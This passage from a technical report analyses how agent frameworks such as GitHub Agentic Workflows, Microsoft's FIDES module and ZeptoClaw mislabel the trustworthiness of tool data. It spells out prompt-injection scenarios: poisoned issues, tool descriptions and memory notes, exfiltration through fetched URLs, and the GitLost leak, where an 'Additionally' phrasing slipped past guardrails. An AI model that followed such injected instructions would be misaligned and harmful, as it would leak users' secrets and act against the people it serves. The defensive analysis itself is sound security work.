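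To exploit a wrongly trusted tool, an attacker has to find the tool's data source and write an instruction into it. The agent then has to read that instruction while the rest of its context is trusted, the model has to follow it, and a tool worth misusing has to be available. Each of these requirements makes harm less likely in a given run, but an agent that runs thousands of times a day gives the attacker many chances, and the wrong label stays in place until someone finds it.

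## How do sources an attacker can write to come to be marked as trusted?

An integrity label has to record who could have written the data, but developers usually label a source by the system it comes from. Code in a private repository and a customer database on the company's own server therefore both look trustworthy, even though a company's own systems hold plenty of text from outsiders. The customer database, for example, contains whatever people typed into the sign-up form.

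The usual rule for combining labels gives the right answer if the developer starts from the writers. Let W(s) be the set of people and programs that can put text into a source s, and let ℓ(w) be the integrity label of a writer w. The label of the source is then the join over all its writers,

ℓ(s) = ⊔ ℓ(w), for every w in W(s),

so one untrusted writer is enough to make the source untrusted. The hard part is finding W(s), because copying enlarges it. If a program copies text from source r into source s, everyone in W(r) belongs in W(s) as well. The database's access list may have a single entry, the company's web application, but that application copies from a form that anyone can fill in. Access lists name the accounts that can write, which may be far fewer than the people whose words those accounts pass on.

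*GitInject* (2026) lists some of the people who can write to a coding agent's sources, including outside contributors who describe their proposed changes, anonymous users who post issues, and programmers of third-party libraries, who write comments in the code. The library programmers are easy to forget, but a team that copies a library into its repository also copies their comments, even if only employees can commit.

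### Private repositories and GitHub's labels

GitHub has two labelling schemes for agents, and both use a repository's visibility as evidence of whether its content can be trusted. One is in its MCP server, which gives agents tools for reading and changing repositories. The server labels content from public repositories untrusted and content from private ones trusted.

Making a repository private restricts who can read it, so visibility is a sound basis for a confidentiality label but only a rough guide to integrity. It is reasonable to guess that text in a private repository can be trusted, since strangers can't open issues there and colleagues write most of the text. The guess fails when colleagues or their software bring in text from elsewhere.

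Suppose a company's support desk automatically opens an issue in a private repository for every customer email. An attacker with no access to the repository emails the support address, describing a plausible problem with exporting data and adding a paragraph that tells the agent to change a deployment file. An engineer then asks an agent to work through the new issues. The server labels the attacker's issue (trusted, private), so the context stays trusted, and a call to write_file passes its integrity check.

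The same problem arises when an employee pastes a user's crash report into an issue. It also arises when a monitoring service opens an issue for each server error and quotes the web request that caused it, because whoever sent the request chose its wording.

Microsoft's triage agent would have handled the support email correctly, because its read_issue tool marks every issue as untrusted. The two schemes give the same issue opposite integrity labels. Which scheme suits a private repository depends on whether anything imports outside text into it, and neither scheme checks for this.

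### Integrity levels in GitHub Agentic Workflows

The other scheme is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026. A team writes instructions in a Markdown file, and an AI agent carries them out when a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. The agent runs inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

GitHub's reference page on integrity filtering describes a gateway between the agent and GitHub. The gateway gives each issue, comment or pull request (a proposed code change) one of five integrity levels, and removes items below a minimum, called min-integrity, before they reach the model. It leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, whereas FIDES would let the agent read such an item and then restrict what the agent can do.

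Levels depend mainly on author association, GitHub's record of how a person is connected to a repository. The last column of the table shows what an attacker needs to satisfy each rule.

| Level | What GitHub places there | How an outsider's text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, by any author | A maintainer merges the outsider's pull request |
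| approved | Content by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches of the same public repository; everything in private repositories; recognised bots; listed trusted users | A trusted account repeats the text, a maintainer approves it, or something copies it into a private repository |
| unapproved | Content by contributors and first-time contributors | The outsider sends the project a pull request |
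| none | Everything else, including content by people with no connection to the project | The outsider opens a GitHub account |
| blocked | Content by users on a block list | The outsider switches to another account, which starts at none |

A minimum admits its own level and all those above it, and no minimum admits blocked users.

The top level applies to a whole pull request, including the author's description. A maintainer who merges the pull request has accepted its code, but a reviewer may only have skimmed the description.

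*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains how the gateway divides the work. A component called a guard assigns tags using rules about things like collaborators and merged commits. A separate reference monitor compares sets of tags without interpreting them. This keeps the enforcing code small and lets GitHub add other data sources later, but the reference monitor cannot detect when a tag rests on a bad rule.

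For a public repository where nobody has set a minimum, GitHub applies `approved` automatically. For private and internal repositories, it applies no filter, so content from every user reaches the agent. Setting `approved` by hand in a private repository would change very little, because GitHub already counts every item there as approved. The filter would catch only items that someone had explicitly blocked or marked down. The attacker's support email would be treated the same as a note from the head of engineering, and only a minimum of `merged` would keep it out.

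### Bots and overrides

Recognised bots also count as approved. They include Dependabot, which proposes updates to the libraries a project uses, and github-actions, the account that automated workflows normally post from. GitHub owns both accounts, but their posts can include text that other people wrote. Dependabot's pull requests usually quote a library's release notes, which the library's maintainers wrote. A workflow that turns web form submissions into issues posts whatever the visitor typed.

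An agent can make untrusted text count as trusted in the same way. Suppose a triage agent with a low minimum trust level reads a stranger's issue and posts a summary under the github-actions account. A second workflow, with its minimum set to approved, filters out the issue but accepts the summary. Any instruction the first agent copied into the summary then counts as approved text. FIDES and *SPA* avoid this by giving a model's output the combined label of its inputs. GitHub's published rules are based on the author, the merge status, the repository's visibility and a few overrides, and don't account for what a bot read before posting.

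The overrides let a maintainer change the level of particular people or items. An entry in trusted-users raises everything from a named account to approved, which is meant for contractors and partner developers. An entry in approval-labels does the same for any item with a given GitHub label, the kind of tag that projects use to mark an issue as a bug or a duplicate. There are also refusal labels, which lower an item to none. GitHub works out a base level from the author, merge status and visibility, and then applies the first of these rules that matches:

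1. If the author is on the block list, deny the item.
2. If the item has a refusal label, set its level to none.
3. If the author is a trusted user, set the level to max(base, approved).
4. If the item has an approval label, set the level to max(base, approved).
5. Otherwise, keep the base level.

Both promotions are forms of endorsement. Trusting a user is broader because it covers everything the account will ever post, including text that a contractor pastes from a customer. Someone who reads only the workflow file may also not know which users are trusted, because GitHub merges the list of trusted users in each workflow file with a central list that an organisation can keep in a variable.

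An approval label covers a single item, but the rule checks only whether the label is present, not who added it. GitHub restricts who can add labels by hand, but software can add them too. GitHub Next uses "triaged" as one of its sample approval labels. If an agent does a project's triage, an attacker could write an issue that persuades the agent to apply that label, and the issue would then pass the filter for every workflow that accepts it. A project can also attach labels to an issue template, so that any issue created from the template gets them, whoever opens it. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* warns that a label added by automation doesn't make the text of an issue trustworthy.

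GitHub offers a stricter alternative in which a thumbs-up or heart promotes an item. The gateway checks who reacted and by default counts only people whose own level is at least "approved". With either method, whoever opened an issue can edit it after a maintainer has endorsed it, and the published rules contain no step that withdraws the endorsement.

### Lowering the minimum to serve newcomers

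Public projects exist partly to get input from strangers, and a minimum integrity level of `approved` hides most of it. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counted 439 items that the filter removed in one week across 13 workflow runs. Every item had a level of `none` or `unapproved`, and the workflow required `approved`. Two triage workflows accounted for 315 of the removals, or about 72%. Those workflows existed only to sort incoming issues, so the filter withheld the material they needed.

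GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends starting with a workflow called Repo Assist, which reads and classifies each new issue or pull request and passes work on to other agents. Repo Assist lowers the automatic minimum to unapproved so that it can read issues from contributors and first-time contributors.

At that setting, an attacker who gets one typo fix merged can put text in front of the agent from then on. GitHub accepts this risk because it also limits what the agent can do. A workflow must declare each change it may make to GitHub, such as adding a label or posting a comment, which GitHub calls safe outputs, and the runtime rejects any other change. If an injected instruction tells Repo Assist to open a pull request, the attempt fails unless the workflow declares that action. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists vetting all writes as a basic principle of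 the design.

The trade-off is sensible as long as labels and comments are harmless. In the guide's design they can affect other agents, because agents that can change code rely on Repo Assist as a gate. An attacker who can influence its classification can influence what those agents work on. If one of its labels also marks approval, the attacker's text reaches those agents too.

The guide also claims that Repo Assist sees all incoming content, including content from untrusted users, but this contradicts the levels it lists. People with no previous relationship to the project have the level `none`, which is below Repo Assist's minimum. They include users who have never contributed code and want to report a bug. A maintainer who notices the missing reports has a good reason to lower the minimum again, to `none`, and the agent will then read content from anyone with an account.

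Lowering the minimum to suit one workflow's job becomes a labelling error when the workflow's permissions aren't limited to match. A maintainer might copy the Repo Assist settings into a workflow that also edits files, or add a powerful output to Repo Assist months later. The text the workflow reads is no more trustworthy than before, but once it passes the filter, nothing in the run marks it as untrusted.

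### The GitLost disclosure

In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed an attack in which a public issue led an Agentic Workflow to publish a file from a private repository. According to Levi's *GitLost*, the workflow was set to run when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

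The issue was made to look like a note from a vice-president of sales with three questions. One was about the colour of the login page, and another was a request for the contents of the README file in the public repository. The last began with "Additionally" and was a request for the README file in a private repository. The agent answered all three in a public comment. Levi reports that GitHub had guardrails against this, and that adding "Additionally" led the model to reframe its output instead of refusing. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so no outside organisation lost data.

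Levi writes that an attacker needs no credentials or access and only has to open an issue and wait. The published accounts lack the details needed to tell whether integrity filtering would have stopped such an attacker.

MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings from Noma's public repository. They contain no `min-integrity` and no `allowed-repos`, the setting that limits which repositories the agent may read. Under GitHub's documented rule, a public repository that sets no minimum automatically gets a minimum of `approved`. The compiled workflow has a place for the minimum, but GitHub fills it in at run time, so the file doesn't show the value.

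An issue's level also depends on who opened it. An issue from the repository's owner gets the level "approved", and one from a stranger gets "none". Assigning an issue doesn't change its level. MCP Directory states that the researchers assigned the issue themselves but doesn't identify the account that opened it.

GitHub describes the filter as acting on the agent's calls to GitHub tools, so if a workflow copies the text of the triggering issue straight into the prompt, that text may not pass through the gateway.

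| How the issue's text reached the model | Opened by an owner, member or collaborator | Opened by a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Through a tool call, with a minimum of approved | The filter lets it through | The filter removes it |
| Through a tool call, with no minimum | The filter lets it through | The filter lets it through |
| Copied into the prompt outside the gateway | No filtering | No filtering |

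The demonstration shows that an agent with these permissions will follow an instruction in an issue and leak a private file. It doesn't show whether a stranger could have caused the leak with the automatic minimum in force, or whether the filter would have prevented it.

Two other settings would have stopped the leak regardless of who opened the issue. If allowed-repos had named only the public repository, the gateway would have refused to fetch the private file. A token without access to the private repository would also have prevented the fetch. The permissions in the workflow file covered only its own repository, so the wider access came from a credential that the researchers had configured separately. The minimum could not have protected the file, because everything in a private repository counts as approved or higher.

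A confidentiality ceiling like the one on the triage agent's post_comment tool would also have blocked the comment. GitHub tracks the confidentiality of what an agent reads but doesn't yet act on it, and GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering therefore cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The output guard in Noma's workflow limited which action the agent could take but did not restrict the content.

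Several developers objected on Noma's issue page that GitHub wasn't at fault, because the researchers had created the broad token and given it to an agent. MCP Directory agrees that the researchers chose the token, but argues that any demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar token. It expects that some do, but has no figures. The case is good evidence that combining an overbroad credential with public input is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about integrity labels.

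According to MCP Directory, Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing, and GitHub didn't change its code. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub didn't respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. It also reports that GitHub hadn't added Noma's proposed documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast, however, reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. The reports may differ because they were written at different times.

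The pattern was already known from attacks on agents connected to GitHub through MCP, including one by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner that Willison describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. After GitLost, the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra said that "the private repo was never a security boundary. It was an organisational one" (quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, 2026). He was talking about secrecy, but the remark also applies to integrity, because a private repository shows which organisation the text belongs to but not who wrote it.

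### One label for several authors

Even a developer who checks who wrote the data may not find a single author. Many tools return records whose fields come from different people, so one label for the whole record will be wrong for some fields.

An agent in a support system might read tickets through a get_ticket tool. Each ticket has a status that staff set, an amount from the billing system, and a message from the customer. The developer labels tickets as trusted because staff manage them. A user asks the agent to refund every ticket whose status is "refund approved", and the refund tool requires a trusted context. One customer has written a message that looks like an internal notice and says staff have approved refunds on all of that customer's tickets. The message enters the context as trusted text along with the status, so if the model acts on it, the refunds go through.

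Labelling the whole ticket untrusted prevents this, but then the agent can't read a status without tainting its context, and every refund needs approval. Labelling each field separately lets the planner read the status and the amount as trusted data while the message stays in a variable. The refund decision then depends only on what staff and the billing system entered.

Labels on individual fields also need to reflect who chose the value. Some fields look like the system's own data even though an outsider set them, such as the name of an uploaded file or the priority a customer picked from a menu.

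GitHub's gateway assigns one trust level to each issue, comment or pull request. It can therefore remove a stranger's comment from a review thread and keep the maintainers' replies, which the MCP server's single label for a whole result doesn't allow. But a single item can still contain text from more than one author. If a maintainer quotes the stranger's comment in a reply, the whole reply counts as approved, including the quotation.

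### Tool descriptions

An MCP server supplies a name and a plain-language description for every tool, and the model uses these to decide which one to call. A defence that labels only tool results gives the description no label of its own, so the description is trusted as much as the developer's instructions. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's configuration is trusted. That is reasonable for descriptions the developer wrote, but whoever runs a third-party server writes its tool descriptions and can usually change them. MCP Directory uses the established term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions.

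Suppose a finance team connects its agent to a currency converter that another company operates. The description explains that the tool returns today's exchange rate. It adds that the agent must first read the file of saved bank details and include its contents in a field called "reference", so that the rate matches the account. A user then asks for a price in euros, and the run goes like this:

1. The context starts as (trusted, public), with the description already in it.
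2. The agent reads the file of bank details, and the context becomes (trusted, private).
3. The agent calls the converter with the bank details as an argument. The developer thought of the converter as a tool for looking things up and gave it no confidentiality ceiling, so the call runs.
4. The converter's operator receives the bank details, and the user receives a correct exchange rate.

An integrity rule on the converter wouldn't have helped, because no data marked untrusted entered the context. A confidentiality ceiling of public would have stopped the call at step 3. Tools that allow a call if either the context is trusted or the readers are entitled to the data lack even that protection. The same description could have told the agent to email the file to a new address, and the rule that Costa and colleagues wrote for send_email would have allowed it.

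Marking such descriptions as untrusted would block every tool that requires a trusted context, because the model has to read the descriptions before it can do anything, which would make the context untrusted from the first step. In practice, the developer can either replace the supplier's description with one written in-house or review the supplier's text and endorse it. An endorsement covers only the wording the developer reviewed, so it has to lapse when the supplier changes the description.

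### Memory that loses its origin

Agents that work over days or weeks save notes for later runs. If an agent saves only the text of a note, without its taint label, a later run finds an unlabelled file in the project's storage, written by the project's own agent. A developer who labels sources by channel will mark that file as trusted.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* uses the term "cache poisoning" for cases where a run at a lower integrity level writes to a shared store and a run at a higher level uses the data without checking where it came from. For example, suppose an attacker opens an issue about failing macOS builds and writes that the maintainers have agreed to fix them by downloading a certain script. A triage workflow with a minimum integrity level of `none` reads the issue, and its agent saves the claim as a note about known problems. Later, a second workflow,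 which is allowed to change code and has a minimum level of `merged`, reads the note and adds the script to the build. The second workflow's filter worked correctly but couldn't block the issue, because the issue never reached it.

This breaks the rule against low-integrity data flowing upwards, which comes from the Biba integrity model. The specification instead describes it as a violation of the Bell–LaPadula model, Biba's counterpart for secrecy, which permits writing to a higher level.

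GitHub addresses this by keeping a separate branch of the memory for each integrity level, and only runs at that level write to it. The note about the script would go into the `none` branch, so a run that relied on the `merged` branch wouldn't find it. *SPA* stores a label with each saved result, which is more precise because GitHub chooses the branch by the minimum level set for the run, not by what the run read. A run with a minimum of `none` writes to the lowest branch even if it read only merged code.

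Any mistake in the levels also carries over to the separate branches. In a private repository that imports customer emails, a run whose minimum level is "approved" reads the emails as approved text and saves its notes in the approved branch. Correcting the configuration afterwards doesn't correct the notes. GitHub partly addresses this by identifying the stored memory with a hash, a short code computed from the workflow's policy, so that a changed policy doesn't reuse old notes unnoticed. According to the specification, the hash covers the minimum level, the repositories, the blocked users, and the trusted users and bots, but not the approval labels. If a maintainer discovers that an agent has been applying "triaged" to attackers' issues and removes that label from the approval labels, the hash stays the same, and later runs can still read the notes made while the label was in force.

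## How do defaults and software defects produce wrong labels?

A developer who labels most tools carefully still depends on a default for any tool they forget, and on the software that stores, combines and compares the labels. A bad default or a bug can therefore mislabel data whose source nobody has considered. The FIDES module in Microsoft's Agent Framework is a useful example because it is new and experimental, and its documentation is inconsistent.

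### Two accounts of a forgotten label

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the post that launched the module on 20 May, lists as a limitation that the framework treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. The post asks readers whether untrusted would be a better default. Microsoft's documentation, however, gives the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public, and describes this as secure by default.

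Suppose the developer of the GitHub triage agent adds a web search tool and forgets to label it. With the trusted default, a malicious page enters the main model's context as trusted text, and a call to write_file passes if the rest of the context is clean. With the untrusted default, the framework hides the page in a variable. If the developer has turned hiding off, the page taints the context and the call fails.

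It is unclear which versions use which default. The launch post covers version 1.3.0 of the core package and later, so its description should at least fit 1.3.0. The documentation doesn't tie its default to a version. Microsoft may have changed the code after asking for feedback, or one of the descriptions may have been wrong from the start. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's notes for versions 1.23.0 to 1.26.0. They list several changes to FIDES but none to this default, so any switch probably came before 1.23.0 in October 2026. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by setting default_integrity explicitly.

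Agent Framework passes text in units called Content items, and Microsoft's documentation also states that an item without a label counts as trusted and public. That default is reasonable for text the developer wrote, but tools return Content items too. If the developer extends read_issue to return strangers' comments as a second item and labels only the first, two documented rules conflict, because the comments are trusted under the rule for unlabelled items but untrusted under the rule for unlabelled tool output.

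Some text reaches the model without passing through a tool, such as saved memories or retrieved documents that a context provider can add to the prompt. According to Releasebot, Microsoft added an optional message_labeler function in version 1.26.0, in November 2026, so that an application can classify such messages itself. If developers don't supply this function, they again depend on a default.

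### When a tool inherits the labels of its arguments

Microsoft's documentation gives two different rules for tools that declare no integrity and return unlabelled results. One rule gives the result the combined label of the tool's inputs, while the table of options assigns it the value of `default_integrity`. The documentation doesn't explain which rule applies.

Inheritance is correct for a tool that only transforms its input, such as one that summarises a text. In the formal model of FIDES, the label of a result joins the labels of the decision, of the arguments, and of every outside variable the tool may read. Inheritance keeps only the arguments:

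ℓ(result) = ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

When the decision is trusted, this agrees with the full rule for any tool that reads nothing beyond its arguments. A web fetcher reads a page that somebody else wrote, and the formula has no term for that page. With an unlabelled fetcher, an attack could go like this:

1. A user asks the agent to look up a version number at a given address and enter it in a configuration file. The request is trusted and public, and so is the address.
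2. The agent calls fetch_page with the address.
3. The page contains an attacker's instruction to add a download script to the build. The framework labels the page trusted and public because the address was.
4. The framework hides only untrusted results, so the main model reads the page.
5. The model calls write_file with the attacker's script. The context is still trusted, and the call runs.

If an unlabelled tool's output inherits its label from the tool's arguments, a tool without arguments has no label to inherit. The join of no labels is the lattice's bottom element, which here is trusted and public. If the code follows the rule literally, an unlabelled read_inbox tool that takes no arguments would return emails from strangers as trusted.

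The table shows what each rule would do to four unlabelled tools in an otherwise clean run.

| Tool and input | Correct label | Trusted default | Untrusted default | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a public web page from an address the user typed | untrusted, public | trusted, public | untrusted, public | trusted, public |
| Summarises an untrusted, public issue | untrusted, public | trusted, public | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
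| Adds two numbers the user typed | trusted, public | trusted, public | untrusted, public | trusted, public |
| Reads a salary record for a name the user typed | trusted, private | trusted, public | untrusted, public | trusted, public |

A framework could join the untrusted default with the inherited label. This would be safe for integrity in every row, but it would needlessly mark the sum as untrusted and would still label the salary record public.

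A developer can override inheritance by declaring source_integrity on a tool. This is the right fix for a web fetcher, but it can mislabel the output of a tool that transforms text. Suppose a company writes its own translation tool and declares it trusted because its staff wrote the code. When the tool translates an untrusted email from an attacker, the translation is labelled trusted. Microsoft recommends the setting only for tools that bring in data from elsewhere.

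### A public default fails open

Microsoft writes that, under the default labels of untrusted and public, a tool the developer forgets to label "fails closed rather than open". This is true for integrity, where untrusted is the most restrictive label, but the tool fails open for confidentiality, where public is the least restrictive.

In the triage agent, the private label on files exists only if the code inside read_file attaches it to what the tool returns. Suppose the developer leaves that out, and an attacker's issue tells the agent to publish the passwords in .env:

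1. The agent reads the issue, and the context becomes (untrusted, public).
2. It reads .env, which gets the default label (untrusted, public). The context label doesn't change.
3. It calls post_comment with the passwords. The ceiling is public and the context is public, so the confidentiality check passes.

In Microsoft's walkthrough, the framework stops this attack at the last step, and only because the file is marked private. The file's untrusted label doesn't help, because post_comment declares no integrity rule. Hiding untrusted text from the main model would probably stop this attack, but a leak can also happen without an attacker. A user might ask the agent to explain a failed build on a public issue, and the agent might quote a settings file with a password in it.

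The developer can change the default with the default_confidentiality option. Setting it to private closes most of the gap, but the framework has a third level, user_identity, for personal data and credentials, and a tool with a ceiling of private would still accept unlabelled credentials. Only a default of user_identity fails closed completely, but it would stop the triage agent from posting a comment after any unlabelled tool had returned a result, however harmless. For an agent that can publish things, private seems a better default than public, because a user will report a blocked comment but may never notice a published password.

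### May the triage agent comment after reading an issue?

Microsoft's launch post says that FIDES blocks calls to post_comment while any untrusted content is in scope. The tool's declared policy wouldn't block them, because it sets only a confidentiality ceiling of public, which an issue in a public repository doesn't exceed. The statement could still be true if FIDES blocks any tool call in an untrusted context unless the tool's developer allows it.

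The accepts_untrusted setting specifies whether a tool accepts untrusted input. In the example, the developer sets it to false for write_file and omits it for the other tools. Microsoft doesn't state the default value, and the example contains evidence for both true and false.

| What Microsoft describes | If tools accept untrusted contexts by default | If tools refuse untrusted contexts by default |
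|---|---|---|
| After reading the issue, the agent may call read_file | Consistent | Inconsistent, because read_file declares nothing and has no exemption |
| The framework refuses post_comment while untrusted content is in scope | Inconsistent, because the issue is public | Consistent |
| read_issue needs an exemption to run in an untrusted context | Inconsistent, because it could run anyway | Consistent |

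Neither default fits all three statements. Microsoft has changed the sentence about post_comment in the documentation to refer to "untrusted/private content". If that means content that is both untrusted and private, the confidentiality ceiling explains the refusal, and the second row is no longer evidence against a permissive default. The walkthrough is also evidence for a permissive default, because in it Microsoft attributes the block on post_comment to confidentiality alone. But under a permissive default, the exemption for read_issue would be unnecessary.

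If the default is permissive, an attacker's issue can still lead the agent to post a misleading comment under the project's name. If the default is strict, the user has to approve each comment the agent writes after reading an issue. A developer who copies the example and wants that approval should set accepts_untrusted to false on post_comment instead of relying on the prose.

Microsoft's description of write_file is also inconsistent. In the launch post, Microsoft first says that the tool won't run if its path or body comes from an untrusted source, then says that the framework checks the label of the whole context. These checks can give different results when the framework hides data in variables. In the design by Costa and colleagues, hidden data doesn't taint the context, and a separate ceiling on each argument catches untrusted text before it is written to a file. If Agent Framework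 checked only the context, and hidden data didn't taint it, the agent could write an attacker's text to a file without prompting the user, as long as the text stayed in its variable until the call.

### Bugs in comparing and keeping labels

A bug can make the framework misread or lose a label even when the developer has labelled everything correctly. Some hypothetical bugs in a framework like Microsoft's illustrate this.

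Suppose the framework compares confidentiality levels alphabetically, which can happen if the code stores them as plain text. The correct order is

public < private < user_identity,

and the alphabetical order is

private < public < user_identity.

Alphabetical order puts "private" below "public", which is post_comment's ceiling, so the agent could publish a private file even if the file was labelled correctly. If the same comparison also decided how labels combine, joining a private file with a public issue would produce the label "public".

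The bug would be easy to miss in testing. The level user_identity comes last in both orders, so the framework would correctly block a test call that tried to post somebody's credentials. A tool with a ceiling of private would reveal the bug at once by refusing public data, but the triage agent has no such tool.

Concurrent tool calls can also produce wrong labels if they share security state meant for a single call. Models often request several calls together, and a framework may run them at the same time. Suppose an agent calls read_issue and read_file together, and each call writes its result's label to the same place. If read_file writes last, the framework could attach the file's label, trusted and private, to the attacker's issue. Because the error depends on timing, the same agent could pass a test many times and still mislabel the issue on a later run.

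A program might also keep a conversation between runs but lose its context label. The model can still read the attacker's text from the previous run, but the framework starts the new run with the label set to trusted and public. The attacker then only has to get the agent to wait for the user's next message before calling write_file.

Microsoft has fixed problems in how FIDES handles stored conversations. According to Releasebot, version 1.26.0 classifies replayed messages conservatively if they lack a record of their origin. It also rejects stored conversations that have changed or are only partly available, before the model sees them.

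Version 1.25.0 made FIDES fail closed when a tool's policy is invalid, which implies that an invalid policy, perhaps one with a misspelt confidentiality level, didn't always block a call before. Version 1.24.0 tied each quarantined model to the configuration it belongs to, presumably because two agents in one program could otherwise have ended up using the same quarantined model. The release notes are too brief to show what an attacker could have done with either problem. Still, these fixes are a reason to keep the module up to date, since a correct configuration can't compensate for the bugs.

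### Exemption lists

Strict defaults block some tools that an agent needs, so frameworks let developers exempt tools by name. An exemption can change what a tool is allowed to do or what label its output gets, and the setting names don't make the difference obvious.

In Agent Framework, listing a tool in allow_untrusted_tools lets it run when the context is untrusted, but doesn't change the label of its result. For example, the triage agent's read_issue tool is on the list, and the issues it returns still taint the context. Microsoft also exempts the framework's own tools for querying the quarantined model and opening variables from the check for untrusted context.

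Microsoft intends the list for tools that fetch data, but fetching can also send data out. Suppose the developer exempts fetch_page so that the agent can follow links in issues. An attacker posts an issue with instructions to read .env and then fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the file's contents in the web address. Once the agent has read the issue and the file, its context is untrusted and private. The exemption satisfies the integrity check, so unless fetch_page also has a confidentiality ceiling, the request sends the passwords in the file to the attacker's server. A ceiling of public would block the request, but it would also stop the agent from fetching any page after reading a private file.

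An exemption also covers everything a tool with that name can do. If a supplier later gives read_issue an option to close or edit the issue, the exemption covers that option too.

ZeptoClaw, a personal assistant program with public source code, gives the label ExternalNetwork to the output of every plugin, MCP tool and custom tool by default. It blocks text with that label from shell_execute, the tool that runs commands on the user's computer. Output from tools on a list called trusted_tools doesn't get the label, so a user who adds a tool to the list is in effect claiming that no outsider can write anything the tool returns. If the user lists a plugin that reads support tickets, a customer can put a command in a ticket, and the command won't have the label when the model passes it to shell_execute.

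| | allow_untrusted_tools in Agent Framework | trusted_tools in ZeptoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry changes | The tool may run in an untrusted context | The tool's output no longer gets the ExternalNetwork label |
| Effect on later calls | None, because the output keeps its label | shell_execute accepts the tool's output |
| What still applies | Any confidentiality ceiling on the tool | Detection of secrets, and the label on three built-in network tools even if the user lists them |
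| A dangerous entry | A tool that can also send or change things | A tool that returns text written by outsiders |

ZeptoClaw is strict about sources but checks only four sinks: shell_execute, two tools that make web requests, and one that sends messages. All four block text that looks like a password or key, but only shell_execute blocks text from outside. Any other tool runs without a check. If a user installs an email plugin, ZeptoClaw therefore treats whatever the plugin returns with caution but does not check what it sends for secrets.

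Even with an empty exemption list, ZeptoClaw's check on shell_execute misses most realistic attacks. ZeptoClaw stores the first 200 bytes of each labelled output and blocks a command only if it contains all of that stored text. The project's own test passes because the fetched page contains only a malicious command. On a real page, the command would have other text around it, and the model would copy only the command. The copied command wouldn't contain all of the stored text, so the call would run.

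A second bug can make the code miss even exact copies. The code converts the tool's input to JSON, which writes a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, and then compares the result with the stored text. The stored text keeps its real line breaks, so a page with a line break in its first 200 bytes can never match.

ZeptoClaw's secret detector has the opposite defect. It searches for the opening characters of common keys, including "sk-", anywhere in a text. A catalogue entry for a desk-mounted lamp contains "sk-", so ZeptoClaw labels the entry as a secret and then blocks the agent from sending a message that quotes it.

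## What does it cost to mark too much as untrusted?

Marking a trustworthy source as untrusted lets no attack through, but a single wrong label can block a lot of work, because the restriction spreads from the data to everything the agent does afterwards.

### How one email blocks the rest of a run

Suppose a user asks an office agent to prepare for a supplier's visit. The agent should look up the date in the calendar, read the supplier's latest email, book a room, save an agenda and pay the caterer's deposit. The calendar is trusted, but the email is not. The tools for the last three steps run only in a trusted context, and the agent cannot hide data from its model.

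| Step | Call | Context before the call | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_calendar | trusted | Runs, and the context stays trusted |
| 2 | read_email | trusted | Runs, and the context becomes untrusted |
| 3 | book_room | untrusted | Blocked |
| 4 | write_file | untrusted | Blocked |
| 5 | send_money | untrusted | Blocked |

The user asked for the room and the deposit directly, and the email is irrelevant to both. But the framework can't detect which parts of the context the model used, so it blocks both calls. This build-up of restrictive labels is known as label creep. If the agent had booked the room and paid the deposit before opening the email, both calls would have run. If the email had come from an internal mailing list that no outsider can write to, the untrusted label would have blocked three calls without protecting anyone.

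Kravchenko and colleagues prove a general version of this for APPA. Their labels pair a set of permitted readers with a trust level. They put more restrictive labels lower in the ordering, so labels combine with a meet, written ∧, instead of a join. If a run starts with the label L₀ and its reads contribute the labels a₁ to aₙ, their collapse proposition gives the final label as

L₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ.

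A single label, updated throughout the run, records which readers may see everything the agent has read and the lowest trust level it has met. Reading the same things in a different order, or reading something twice, doesn't change the final label. The label can only tighten, and only a limited number of times. With five permitted readers and two trust levels, it can tighten at most six times, once for each reader removed and once for the loss of trust.

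Reading more therefore can't clear a block caused by low trust or an excluded recipient, so an agent that responds to a refusal by looking for more information will stay blocked.

The collapse also means that the cost isn't proportional to the number of untrusted labels. Suppose an agent makes m tool calls, and b of them, at random positions, return untrusted data. On average the first of these comes at position (m + 1)/(b + 1). The expected share of calls that either return untrusted data or come after it is therefore

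b(m + 1) / (m(b + 1)).

In a run of 20 calls, one untrusted result affects 52.5% of the calls, four affect 84%, and ten affect about 95%. If three of the four untrusted labels are mistakes, correcting one lowers the share only from 84% to 79%. The developer has to correct all three to lower it to 52.5%.

### Dividing the work among several agents

Splitting a task among agents with separate contexts should limit the spread of taint, since an untrusted email then taints only the agent that reads it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this helps, using a simulator with no language model.

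The simulator generates random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and divides the calls among the agents. It marks some calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call takes on a high-sensitivity label and passes it on whenever it sends context to another agent. If two agents have no direct link, the context travels through the agents between them, which also take on the label. Nothing ever removes a label. Gregory and colleagues model sensitivity, but untrusted labels would spread by the same rule.

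One measure of utility loss is the share of tool calls that introduce the high label or run under it. Excess loss is the loss in a given network minus the loss in an ideal network with exactly the direct links the task needs.

They varied four things:

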